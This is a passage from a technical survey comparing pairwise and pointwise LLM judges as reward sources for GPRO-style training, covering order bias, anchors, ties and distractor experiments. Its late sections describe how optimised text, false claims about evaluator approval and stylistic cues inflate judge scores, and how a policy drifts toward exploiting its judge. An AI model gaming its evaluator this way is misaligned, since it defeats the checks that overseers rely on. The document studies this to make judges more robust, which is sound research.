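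In a GRPO group, an answer's position in the list is unrelated to its quality, so this bias would also act as noise. A developer can reduce it by rotating the positions so that each answer comes first equally often, though an exact balance is possible only in groups with an odd number of answers. Running every comparison in both orders balances the positions in any group.

### Why cancellation is only partial for probabilities

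Order bias cancels exactly only if the reward is linear in the margin. A preference probability instead follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose one answer is as good as the anchor and another is better by 1 on the logistic scale. An unbiased judge prefers them to the anchor with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, a gap of 0.23. If both answers are shown first, a bias of 2 towards the first position raises the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.95 and shrinks the gap to 0.07.

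Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap again, but it widens any noise in the probabilities too. It also doesn't restore the spacing. Add a third answer that is worse than the anchor by 1. The unbiased advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, whereas the biased ones are −1.34, +0.28 and +1.06. The ranking survives, but the difference between the middle answer and the best one now counts for about half as much as the difference between the worst and the middle. (If the policy's answers usually beat the anchor, putting them in the position that the judge disfavours does less harm. The gap of 0.23 then shrinks to 0.15.)

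Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did for their preference labels, also leaves some of the damage. In the example, averaging gives 0.50 and 0.61, a gap of 0.11. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives how much sensitivity to quality is lost when judges rank language models. When the quality is nearly equal, the averaged preference responds to quality differences only 1 − D² times as strongly as it would without the order bias. D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second.

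A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90 per cent of the time has a D of 0.8, so it keeps 36 per cent of its sensitivity. In held-out tests on 15 judges, the logarithms of the observed and predicted losses had a correlation of 0.99. The model in *OSCAR* also implies that converting each probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before averaging cancels the bias completely, provided the probabilities haven't already collapsed to 0 or 1.

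### Anchors that every answer beats

A hard verdict is the flattest curve, with a single step where the margin changes sign. If an unbiased judge compares the four original answers with an anchor of quality 6.5, only the answer of quality 7.0 wins, and the advantages are the same as for the whole-point scores. A bias of 0.5 towards the policy's answers cancelled exactly when the margins were used as rewards, but here it gives even the weakest answer a positive margin, of 0.1. All four answers win, so all the advantages are zero and the prompt produces no update.

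A badly chosen anchor does the same without any order effect. If the policy beats the anchor with probability p on each answer, independently, the chance that all G verdicts agree is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For eight answers this is under 1 per cent when p is 0.5, 43 per cent when p is 0.9 and 92 per cent when p is 0.99. A fixed anchor can therefore start out informative and become useless as the policy improves.

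*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar loss in the evaluation of finished models. When OpenAI's o3 was the anchor, the model that all the others were compared with, it beat every one of them on about 500 of 750 samples, so those samples gave no information about which of the others was better. Models of middling ability made the best anchors.

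Taking the anchor from the current policy keeps its quality close to that of the answers being judged, but the same answer earns a lower reward as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues consider this a source of instability and generate their anchors from a fixed reference model. GRPO removes any change that affects all the rewards in a group equally, so the drift mainly affects monitoring and which quality differences the verdicts can detect.

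Comparing each answer with several anchors of different quality lets the reward, now the share of anchors beaten, distinguish more levels of quality. The rewards in a group are then less likely to be all equal, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can enlarge a small difference. If seven of eight answers beat the same number of anchors and the eighth beats one more, the eighth gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, just as if the eighth had beaten every anchor and the others none. A single verdict, possibly a mistaken one, then determines the update for that prompt.

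*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that make recommendations, proves that when rewards are averages of n votes, GRPO can amplify one vote up to n-fold by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The paper describes this as a worst case, and the division helped in its runs with a 2-billion-parameter model. Rewards of 0 or 1 are safer. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that, in groups of up to 16 answers, the standard deviation of such rewards is at least 0.24 unless they are all equal, so the division enlarges them at most about fourfold.

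### Win rates that always average one half

The constant average of a win-rate reward follows from a count of the wins. If every pair has exactly one winner, the G answers share G(G − 1)/2 wins. Each answer takes part in G − 1 comparisons, so the average win rate is

[G(G − 1)/2] / [G(G − 1)] = 1/2

Counting a tie as half a win for each side gives the same average, so the rewards can't show that the whole group is bad.

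Pointwise scores also stop showing how good a group is overall once GRPO subtracts the mean, so both protocols make the least bad answer more probable even when every answer in the group is bad. But a developer can still use the raw scores from before the subtraction. If the judge's scale is steady enough, the developer can track their average, drop groups that fall below a minimum, or compare rewards across prompts. Win rates within a group can't be used in these ways because they only measure how its answers compare with each other.

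The constant average also changes the training objective. With ordinary scores, subtracting the group's mean makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction, and the policy moves towards a higher average score. Gao and colleagues show that no policy can raise the group's average win rate, because one answer's gain is another's loss. GRPO still produces updates because it rewards each answer for its own wins, which favours answers that beat what the policy currently writes. If the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking, this leads towards the best answers the policy can find, but if they form a cycle, no answer is best and the policy may keep moving from one to the next.

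Gao and colleagues also note that the win rate can count for more than intended when developers add another term to the reward, such as a length penalty. If GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the win rate gets G/(G − 1) times its intended weight relative to that term, where G is the number of answers in the group. This factor is 2 for two answers and 8/7 for eight.

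### How many calls the judge needs

| Method | Calls per prompt | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | G | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Comparison with one anchor | G | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Comparison with n anchors (here n = 8) | G × n | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| All pairs, one order | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
| All pairs, both orders | G(G − 1) | 56 | 240 | 4,032 |

Running both orders also doubles the calls for anchors. With one call per comparison, n anchors need fewer calls than all pairs of G answers only if n is below (G − 1)/2. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used eight anchors for eight answers, which takes 64 calls, compared with 28 for all pairs. Training with anchors was still faster, at 10.6 hours compared with 13.2, so the number of calls doesn't determine the running time by itself. Part of the difference may be because the anchors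 were ready in advance, so a comparison could begin as soon as the policy had finished one answer.

Liu and colleagues, who also used groups of eight, found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

Sorting the G answers would take roughly G log₂ G comparisons, fewer than testing every pair, because it skips pairs whose results follow from earlier ones. This assumes that the verdicts form a consistent ranking, and one wrong verdict can put several answers in the wrong place.

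A developer could also use the extra calls for scoring. Comparing all pairs of eight answers in both orders takes 56 calls, enough to score each answer seven times. Averaging the seven scores would cut the standard deviation of independent errors by a factor of about 2.6. It could also separate answers that tie on a single whole-point score, provided that the judge samples its scores instead of always giving the most probable one.

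## Experiments that add irrelevant features to an answer

The measurement model gave each distractor feature one weight for a judge that compares answers and another for a judge that scores them, but did not specify the size of either. An experimenter can estimate both weights by changing only the style of an answer and running the judge again. Tripathi and colleagues did this with the same four judges under both protocols, and found the judges far easier to distract when they compared answers than when they scored them. How strongly this result favours scoring depends on how one interprets tied scores.

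### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues call the effect distracted evaluation. Take a prompt x, an answer y and the criterion p that the judge's instructions state. Now add a feature f to the answer that leaves its quality under p unchanged, and call the new version y_f. The judge is distracted if

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

where R is the judge's assessment, whether a score or a verdict. The paper uses three features: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (dense, academic wording) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive politeness).

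The experiment on MT-Bench used answers from six older chatbots, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B. The judges were two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge first picked a winner from the original answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to add one feature, such as assertiveness, and was instructed not to change any facts or correct any mistakes. The judge compared the pair again, and its preference had flipped if it now favoured the rewritten answer. For example, one original answer gives 15 as the number of people who boarded a bus, when the correct number is 38. The assertive version keeps the wrong number and describes it as "indisputable".

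For comparisons, Tripathi and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and combined its probabilities for A, B and a tie, so a simple bias towards the first answer shouldn't explain the flips. For scoring, they computed an expected score on a scale of 1 to 7. The table gives the percentage of preferences that flipped.

| Judge | Assertive, scoring | Assertive, comparison | Prolix, scoring | Prolix, comparison | Sycophantic, scoring | Sycophantic, comparison | Mean, scoring | Mean, comparison |
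|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 10.5 | 34.0 | 9.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 42.5 | 12.0 | 39.0 | 7.5 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0 | 41.0 | 9.0 | 35.5 | 10.5 | 37.5 | 10.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 35.2 | 10.2 | 36.0 | 8.9 | 32.3 |

Overall, about 35 per cent of preferences flipped under comparison and 9 per cent under scoring. The lowest figure for comparison was twice the highest for scoring. Using a larger judge didn't reliably help. In comparisons, preferences flipped more often with the larger Llama than with the smaller one, but less often with the larger Qwen.

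The paper doesn't report a necessary control, in which o3-mini rewrites the answer without adding any of the three features. o3-mini writes much better than LLaMA-13B, and better prose is arguably part of quality on an open-ended question. The averages for the three features are also suspiciously close (35.5, 35.2 and 34.9 per cent), though flattery and academic jargon have little in common. One would expect this if the rewriting itself caused a good share of the flips. The scoring judges read the same rewrites and flipped far less, so the difference between the protocols still holds. But it is unclear how often the comparing judges flipped because of the tone and how often because the rewrite was better written.

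Ordinary noise could also flip some verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeat the same unedited comparisons 50 times, and on average 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the majority. But those pairs were deliberately close, the order of the answers varied between runs, and the judges sampled their verdicts. Tripathi and colleagues instead read off probabilities in both orders, which should be much steadier, so such noise probably accounts for little of the 35 per cent.

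### Answers that ought to tie

The paper's other dataset controls quality more tightly. It has 400 prompts adapted from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Each prompt pairs a question with three formatting rules, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote answers that follow all three rules and then added the distractor features. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the formatting rules, so an answer and its restyled version should tie.

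The judges gave the two versions identical scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but when comparing them directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, even though the prompt allowed it. Assertiveness swayed the larger judges most easily, while the smaller ones often favoured wordiness.

Even here, holding quality fixed is harder than it sounds. One of the paper's own examples is a question about Arctic weather, with a rule against saying "yes" or "no" anywhere in the answer. The assertive version calls the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart" and says that summer offers "NO REAL WARMTH". Read literally, that breaks the rule twice. A judge that gave both versions the same score would have missed a real fault, and the tie count would record it as a success. (A comparing judge that chose the assertive version would have made a worse mistake than the experiment supposes.)

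The tie rates raise another puzzle. Since expected scores rarely tie, the count probably rests on whole or rounded scores.

### Robust or merely insensitive

Suppose a judge gives every confident answer a bonus of 0.1 points under either protocol. If it rounds its pointwise scores to whole points, and the unrounded scores are spread evenly between whole numbers, the bonus changes the score in 10 per cent of cases and leaves a tie in the other 90 per cent. In a noiseless pairwise comparison, the confident version wins every time. Pointwise scoring therefore appears much less affected by the bias, even though the bias is the same under both protocols.

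A real improvement worth 0.1 points would produce the same figures. Tests on equal answers therefore can't distinguish a judge that ignores tone from one that responds little to any difference between answers. Telling them apart requires measuring how much real quality the distractor can outweigh under each protocol.

Outside controlled datasets, many tied scores are mistakes. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8 per cent of 7,000 pairs, but declared a tie in 3.9 per cent when it compared the two answers directly. Some of the pairs with tied scores had different reference labels. For these pairs, direct comparison was right 66.3 per cent of the time when the difference in labels was small and 94.1 per cent when it was large.

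Giving half credit for ties can make a judge that often fails to tell answers apart look more accurate than it is. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), a study of how extra context affects judges, at first gave half credit whenever two answers received the same score. Under that rule, GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of six judges, at 78.0 per cent, ahead of several stronger reasoning models. Without the half credit, it fell to 65.4 per cent, level with the lowest. The drop implies that about a quarter of its pairs were ties, roughly twice the share for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

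### One, two or three broken rules

Tripathi and colleagues ran a test that comes close to measuring how far an irrelevant feature can make up for a real flaw. For each formatting prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that follows all three rules and others that break one, two or three of them. The researchers then made only the flawed answers more assertive. One prompt asks for a camera advertisement with up to four words in capitals, double quotation marks around the whole text and the keyword "innovative". An answer that uses the keyword but capitalises nothing is worse under the stated criterion, even if it describes the camera in more exciting terms.

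Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B served as judges, and accuracy was the share of prompts on which the judge ranked the compliant answer above the flawed one. Without the added tone, both protocols usually ranked the compliant answer higher, especially when the flawed answer broke more rules. With the added tone, pairwise comparison became much less accurate when the flawed answer broke one or two rules, and the drop was smaller when it broke all three. Pointwise scoring remained about as accurate as before.

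In these cases, a confident tone could outweigh a real fault when the judge compared two answers, but seldom when it scored each one separately. This is better evidence for scoring than the ties or the flips, because scores too coarse to reflect tone should often have missed a single broken rule as well.

The test does favour scoring in one respect, because a judge can check a formatting rule without seeing a second answer. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that separate assessment works well for such attributes. The depth of an explanation or the originality of a story is harder to judge alone. A broken rule may also change a score by a full point or more on a seven-point scale, while a change of tone changes it by a fraction of a point. A coarse scale then registers the broken rule but not the change of tone. If the real differences between answers are also fractions of a point, as they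 often will be when the answers come from a single policy, the scale misses those too.

### A leaderboard that stays put

In the last experiment, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a developer could climb a leaderboard by restyling a model's answers. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by Elo, a chess rating system that turns wins and losses into a single number. To calculate Elo ratings from pointwise scores, they first converted the scores into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and recalculated the ratings.

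With comparisons, the bottom three chatbots (GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) rose considerably. With scores, the ratings moved much less, but the three low-ranked chatbots were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was the most capable of the six. The experiment shows that comparison rankings can be manipulated, but it makes a weak case for using scores instead, because the score ranking was wrong about GPT-4 before any answers were edited.

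### Biases that scores conceal

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* tested judges of speech, where an experimenter can change one property of the sound without changing the words. When the experimenters added a second of silence to each end of synthetic clips, UniSRM, a model trained to assess speech, gave 86 per cent of them the same score as before on a five-point scale, and its average score barely moved. But when it compared each padded clip with the original, its preference rate for the padded one was only 7 per cent, which shows a strong bias against silence that the scores had almost entirely hidden.

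*Louder, Longer, Livelier* also contains a contrary case, in which an irrelevant feature affected scoring more than comparison. Adding half a second of silence to each end of the audio raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by 0.59 points out of ten, while its comparisons showed no clear preference for either version.

The speech judges' preferences were compared with those of human listeners to check which were excessive. In direct comparisons, the judges favoured richer wording 71 per cent of the time on average, counting ties as half, against 55 per cent for people. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence it changed its figure from 70.1 to 69.5 per cent. Tripathi and colleagues' prompts also warned about length, but their judges evidently still favoured wordier answers.

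Sometimes a small difference between answers is what the experimenter wants to measure. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) studies a way of steering a model to put more emphasis on chosen values in its answers. The strength of the steering explained under 3 per cent of the variance in scores from 0 to 10, while the steered answers won 55 to 65 per cent of comparisons. The paper cites Tripathi and colleagues' warning about stylistic distractors but still uses comparison. Scoring's resistance to distractors doesn't help if the scores also miss the change being studied.

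### Newer judges

Tripathi and colleagues used judges from 2024 that are small by current standards. They left out GPT models because these did not provide token probabilities, had written or edited the test answers, and strongly favoured answers in one position. They tested three features, left step-by-step reasoning by the judge to future work, and did not train a policy on the resulting rewards.

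*The Comparative Trap* (2025) also found that comparison worsens judges' biases towards verbose and authoritative answers. More recent text studies cover newer judges but don't test the same edits under both protocols, so they can show whether distraction persists but not which protocol is more vulnerable to it.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each model's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40, but GPT-4o scored only 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent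 of the time.

The same judges responded differently to length. When one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, the two Gemini models and Llama leaned towards the padded answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. The weight one judge gives a distractor is therefore a poor predictor of the weight another will give it.

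*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found much less sign of length bias. It tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench comparisons. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. That is oddly low, because the stronger chatbots in MT-Bench tend to write longer answers as well as better ones, so even a judge with no length bias should show some correlation. The study also didn't vary length while holding quality fixed, so its result doesn't refute the one from Soumik's edited pairs.

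Irrelevant features can also distract current judges when they score. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five judges of edited images, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. They added irrelevant cues and used human annotators and other models to check that the requested edit was still intact. They also measured how much each judge's ratings changed when the cue was absent or when they asked again, a baseline missing from the MT-Bench experiment.

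A false statement that most evaluators liked the edit raised all three ratings (for following the instruction, editing quality and preserving detail) from all five judges. Kimi K2.5's ratings, on a ten-point scale, changed by about 0.5 to 0.6 points on average, roughly twice as much as without a cue. A small sticker changed GPT-5.5's rating for preserved detail by nearly 2 points, compared with about 0.9 when the rating was repeated without it. The sticker is a less clean test than the false statement because it alters the picture, and a judge could reasonably count that as damage.

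In one case, developers abandoned pointwise scoring because of a distractor. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) had small models score their own answers, written with and without a prompt to act as an expert. Mistral-7B gave the higher score to the answers it wrote as a mathematician in 68 of 100 comparisons, but the same persona lowered its MT-Bench mathematics result from 9.05 to 6.10, as rated by a larger judge. The paper attributes this mismatch to the persona's long, step-by-step style, which earned high scores even for wrong answers.

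The replacement was pairwise comparison in both orders, and the expert answer had to win both times to count as the winner. This rule would reduce the expert answer's wins even if comparison were just as biased towards length, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of comparison itself. Comparison could still reduce the bias, because seeing a short answer with a different result gives the judge a reason to check a long, wrong solution that looks thorough by itself.

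### Text optimised to fool the judge

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that text optimised to fool judges was more effective when they scored answers than when they compared them. Ordinary style and optimised text may affect a judge differently, which could explain why this result appears to contradict that of Tripathi and colleagues.

A change of tone has a small effect. In pointwise scoring, rounding often removes it, but it can decide a pairwise comparison between two otherwise similar answers. Optimised text can have a very large effect, and rounding doesn't help once the score moves by several points. Pairwise comparison may then work better, because the judge has an ordinary answer for reference and the manipulated answer has to beat opponents of varying quality, whether it is shown first or second. In pointwise scoring, the judge has no such reference,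 and an inflated score beats every honest score in the group.

Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, the protection depends on the other answer being unmanipulated. With a win-rate reward, both answers come from the policy being trained, so once the policy has learned a trick, both may contain it. An anchor from a fixed reference model would always give the judge an unmanipulated answer to compare against, but the policy might learn to beat that anchor every time.

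Training can also move a policy from one situation to the other. Early on, its answers differ in tone or length mostly by accident, as in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments. Each update favours the differences that the judge rewards, so after enough updates the policy's text is optimised against the judge. The protocol that is more robust at the start of a run may therefore be the less robust one by the end.

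## Tests against human-labelled pairs of answers

Tripathi and colleagues added the distracting features themselves and, for the formatting rules, knew which answer was right. Ordinary requests have no answer key, so researchers ask people which of two answers is better and count how often a judge makes the same choice. A scoring judge's choice is the answer it scores higher. In these tests, judges usually agree with people more often when they compare answers than when they score them. Scoring has done better mainly with weak judges or on pairs in which the worse answer looks better.

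### Ordinary pairs and deceptive ones

*The Comparative Trap*, by Jeong, Park and colleagues, tests both protocols on two sets of pairs. The ordinary set contains 1,131 human judgments of MT-Bench answers. The other is the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, and contains 319 pairs in which the worse answer is attractive but departs from the instruction. One of its prompts asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while the worse one lists many examples, including self-driving cars, voice assistants and fraud detection. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each judge matched.

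| Judge | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparison | Adversarial, scoring | Adversarial, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

On the ordinary pairs, comparison won with all four GPT judges. A fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was 12.6 points more accurate when it scored. On the adversarial pairs, scoring won with every GPT judge, but its lead ranged from 16.3 points for GPT-3.5 down to 1.9 for GPT-4o. (Llama's adversarial result is unclear. One table in the paper puts its accuracy at comparing at 48.6 per cent and another at 61.4, which is also its accuracy at scoring.)

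Random guessing would get 50 per cent on the adversarial pairs. GPT-3.5 did much worse than that with pairwise comparison, so the attractive answers did mislead it, but it did only a little better than guessing with pointwise scoring. The largest advantage for scoring therefore came from a judge too inaccurate to use on such pairs under either protocol.

Jeong and colleagues explain the pattern with a job interview. An interviewer who sees two candidates together may favour the more fluent speaker over the better engineer, but if both speak equally well, seeing them together helps. The evaluability hypothesis can accommodate both this account and the "Dr. Fox" prediction that comparison exposes a slick but empty performance, although the two seem to conflict at first. The number of examples in an answer is as easy to check alone as a formatting rule, but an answer whose only example is a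 vacuum cleaner looks thin next to one that lists many applications.

### How much of the gap comes from ties

Jeong and colleagues also read the scores differently in the two halves of the experiment. People could declare a tie on MT-Bench, so the researchers used the judges' printed scores, which are often equal. LLMBar has no ties, so there they used expected scores, which hardly ever tie. If GPT-4o gave both MT-Bench answers the same score and a person preferred one of them, scoring got no credit. Ties would also explain why GPT-4o, the stronger model, did worse than GPT-4o-mini at scoring the MT-Bench answers.

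In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much such ties reduce accuracy. They had GPT-4o and three small open judges rate answers from 1 to 9, and took each rating both as the most probable score and as the average of the possible scores, weighted by probability. They did the same with pairwise judgments. The average was more accurate than the most probable value in 92 of 120 cases across judges, protocols and datasets.

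In pointwise scoring, using expected scores instead of the most probable ones improved accuracy almost entirely by breaking ties. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 labelled pairs, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17 per cent of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35 per cent. On those tied pairs, expected scores favoured the right answer 72 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 per cent for Llama. With half credit for ties, expected scores raised overall accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for Llama.

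These figures allow a rough estimate of how much ties could have inflated the gap on MT-Bench. GPT-4o got 90.5 per cent of the RewardBench pairs right by comparing, only 2.5 points more than by scoring with expected scores. With printed scores and no credit for ties, it would have got about 75.5 per cent right by scoring, 15 points less than by comparing. Jeong and colleagues found a 17-point lead for comparison with GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The two leads are only roughly comparable, because people also judged some MT-Bench pairs to be ties, and equal scores were correct for those pairs. But on MT-Bench pairs with unanimous human labels, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o was only 2.7 points better at comparing than at scoring with expected scores.

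Jeong and colleagues ran a check of their own on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, this time with expected scores. Comparison still won with all four GPT judges:

| Judge | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 93.9 |

So comparison does have an advantage on ordinary pairs, but for a capable judge it is probably a few points and not fifteen.

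A finer scale doesn't prevent ties by itself. When Wang, Zhang and Choi widened the scale to 1–99, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often, on 20 per cent of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7 per cent. Finer verdicts didn't help pairwise comparison either, with Llama's accuracy falling from 74.2 per cent with two options to 70.0 per cent with five.

Written reasoning made expected scores less informative, as it does with preference probabilities. Llama's expected scores were right 72.7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first and 79.3 per cent when it didn't. This could matter for training, because developers often want a judge to reason, but the study didn't train a policy on either kind of reward.

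All three small judges did best on RewardBench when they scored each answer separately. Wang, Zhang and Choi therefore recommend comparison for large judges and separate scoring for small ones. Llama's result on MT-Bench in *The Comparative Trap* fits this recommendation. One exception is Mistral-7B, which got 74 per cent right on MT-Bench when it scored answers separately and 80 per cent when it scored both in one prompt.

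### Finding the flaw and choosing the answer anyway

A judge that compares two answers might fail on deceptive pairs because it misses the flaw in the worse answer, or because it gives that flaw too little weight. To find out which, Jeong and colleagues had a judge describe the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had described the worse answer's flaws correctly.

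This suggests that weighting is often the problem. It is weaker evidence that comparison causes the problem, because the researchers annotated the explanations themselves and didn't examine scoring judges' mistakes in the same way. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy in comparisons of the adversarial pairs, from 85.9 to 83.1 per cent for GPT-4o and from 68.0 to 63.0 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

PREPAIR, the method the paper proposes, has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. The judge is given the prompt with one answer and writes a short assessment without a score, then does the same for the other answer in a separate call. In a final call, it is given both assessments and picks a winner. In the paper's illustration, the prompt asks for the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One answer is a friendly sentence that gives 2x + 5, and the other is just "4x + 5". The judge writes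 that the friendly answer is wrong before it has to choose between them.

On the adversarial pairs, PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in pairwise comparison from 36.1 to 54.2 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0 to 78.1, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9 to 86.2. The paper's headline gain of 24.48 per cent is the average relative improvement across six judges. The average gain in percentage points is about 11. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were still slightly more accurate with pointwise scoring than with PREPAIR.

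As a control, Jeong and colleagues had the weaker judges write the same kind of separate assessments with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 then reached only 37.6 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 68.7, so nearly all of their improvement with PREPAIR came from hiding the other answer. On MT-Bench, where the other answer is more often useful, PREPAIR made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and lowered the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about 3 points each.

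The assessments add a modest amount of computation if a developer reuses them. A group of eight answers needs eight assessments on top of the 28 comparisons.

In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested PREPAIR on a much larger scale, with 25 open models, 15 evaluation methods and four human-labelled sets. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two accuracies. Whitehouse and colleagues' measure for J1 is stricter because it requires the right verdict in both orders. All 15 methods in *REIFE* end in a comparison, so the study cannot test pointwise scoring.

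PREPAIR had the highest average accuracy, at 67.9 per cent, against 66.2 for asking which answer is better. Most of the gain came from the adversarial pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.5 to 61.8 per cent. Accuracy fell from 70.7 to 69.7 on MT-Bench and from 66.0 to 63.8 on InstruSum, a set of summaries written to detailed instructions. When *REIFE* ranked each method by its accuracy with its best judge, PREPAIR came seventh. PREPAIR seems to help mainly weak judges, so a developer with a strong one might do as well without it.

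### Larger sets and newer judges

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two protocols more directly. Eleven open models compared pairs of answers from five human-labelled sets, and also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The GPT scoring figures below are averages for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while the GPT comparison figures are for GPT-4o alone.

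| Set | Pairs | Open judges, scoring | Open judges, comparison | GPT judges, scoring | GPT-4o, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | 100 | 77.8 | 83.1 | 90.5 | 97.5 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 319 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| MT-Bench | 200 | 68.4 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| InstruSum | 411 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 81.8 |
| HREF | 355 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 90.7 |

With the open judges, scoring was more accurate than comparison only on the adversarial pairs, by 3.3 points. With the GPT judges, it lost that lead. The two GPT columns used different models, but this probably matters little here, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had almost the same accuracy on the adversarial pairs under another comparison prompt (85.4 and 85.3 per cent). Ties are a bigger concern, because a five-point scale must produce many of them. Comparison's lead on the other four sets, which reaches 10 points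 on InstruSum, is therefore probably overstated again.

The wording of the prompt made more difference than the protocol did. Shi and colleagues tried three plain comparison prompts on the adversarial pairs, and the open judges' accuracy was 54.0, 61.7 and 67.8 per cent. That spread is about four times scoring's lead over comparison. The most accurate prompt on these pairs included instructions to check facts and mark down unrequested explanations, but it was the worst of the three on MT-Bench.

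Judges were also more accurate when the prompt included a good reference answer, written by GPT-4o. On the adversarial pairs, the reference raised the open judges' accuracy from 65.0 to 71.7 per cent for scoring and from 61.7 to 74.9 per cent for comparison, which made comparison the more accurate method. Comparison may have gained more because a reference that meets the instruction gives the judge something to compare with the attractive answer.

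More recent judges are still more accurate on ordinary material when they compare, though the margin varies widely. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) used iNews, a dataset of people's reactions to news, and gave the judges a screenshot and a profile of the person. GPT-5.4 ordered 70.1 per cent of pairs correctly when it compared items and 68.3 per cent when it rated them directly. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 70.6 and 68.5 per cent. On two other kinds of rating, comparison was ahead by anything from practically nothing to about 4 points. However, the judges were predicting one person's reaction, which is quite different from judging an answer.

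In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 had a far larger gap between comparison and scoring. When ties counted as half correct, comparison agreed with the reference labels on 80.6 per cent of pairs and scoring on 60.5 per cent. Among pairs that didn't tie, the figures were 81.1 and 75.2 per cent, so most of the 20-point gap came from GPT-5 often giving both answers the same score. The reference labels were stored scores released with the answers, and are at best an indirect record of human preferences.

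*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared model reviewers with human scores and traced the advantage of pairwise comparison over pointwise scoring to where the scores fell on the scale. The advantage disappeared after an adjustment to each method's own base rate, so comparison had not put the papers in a better order.

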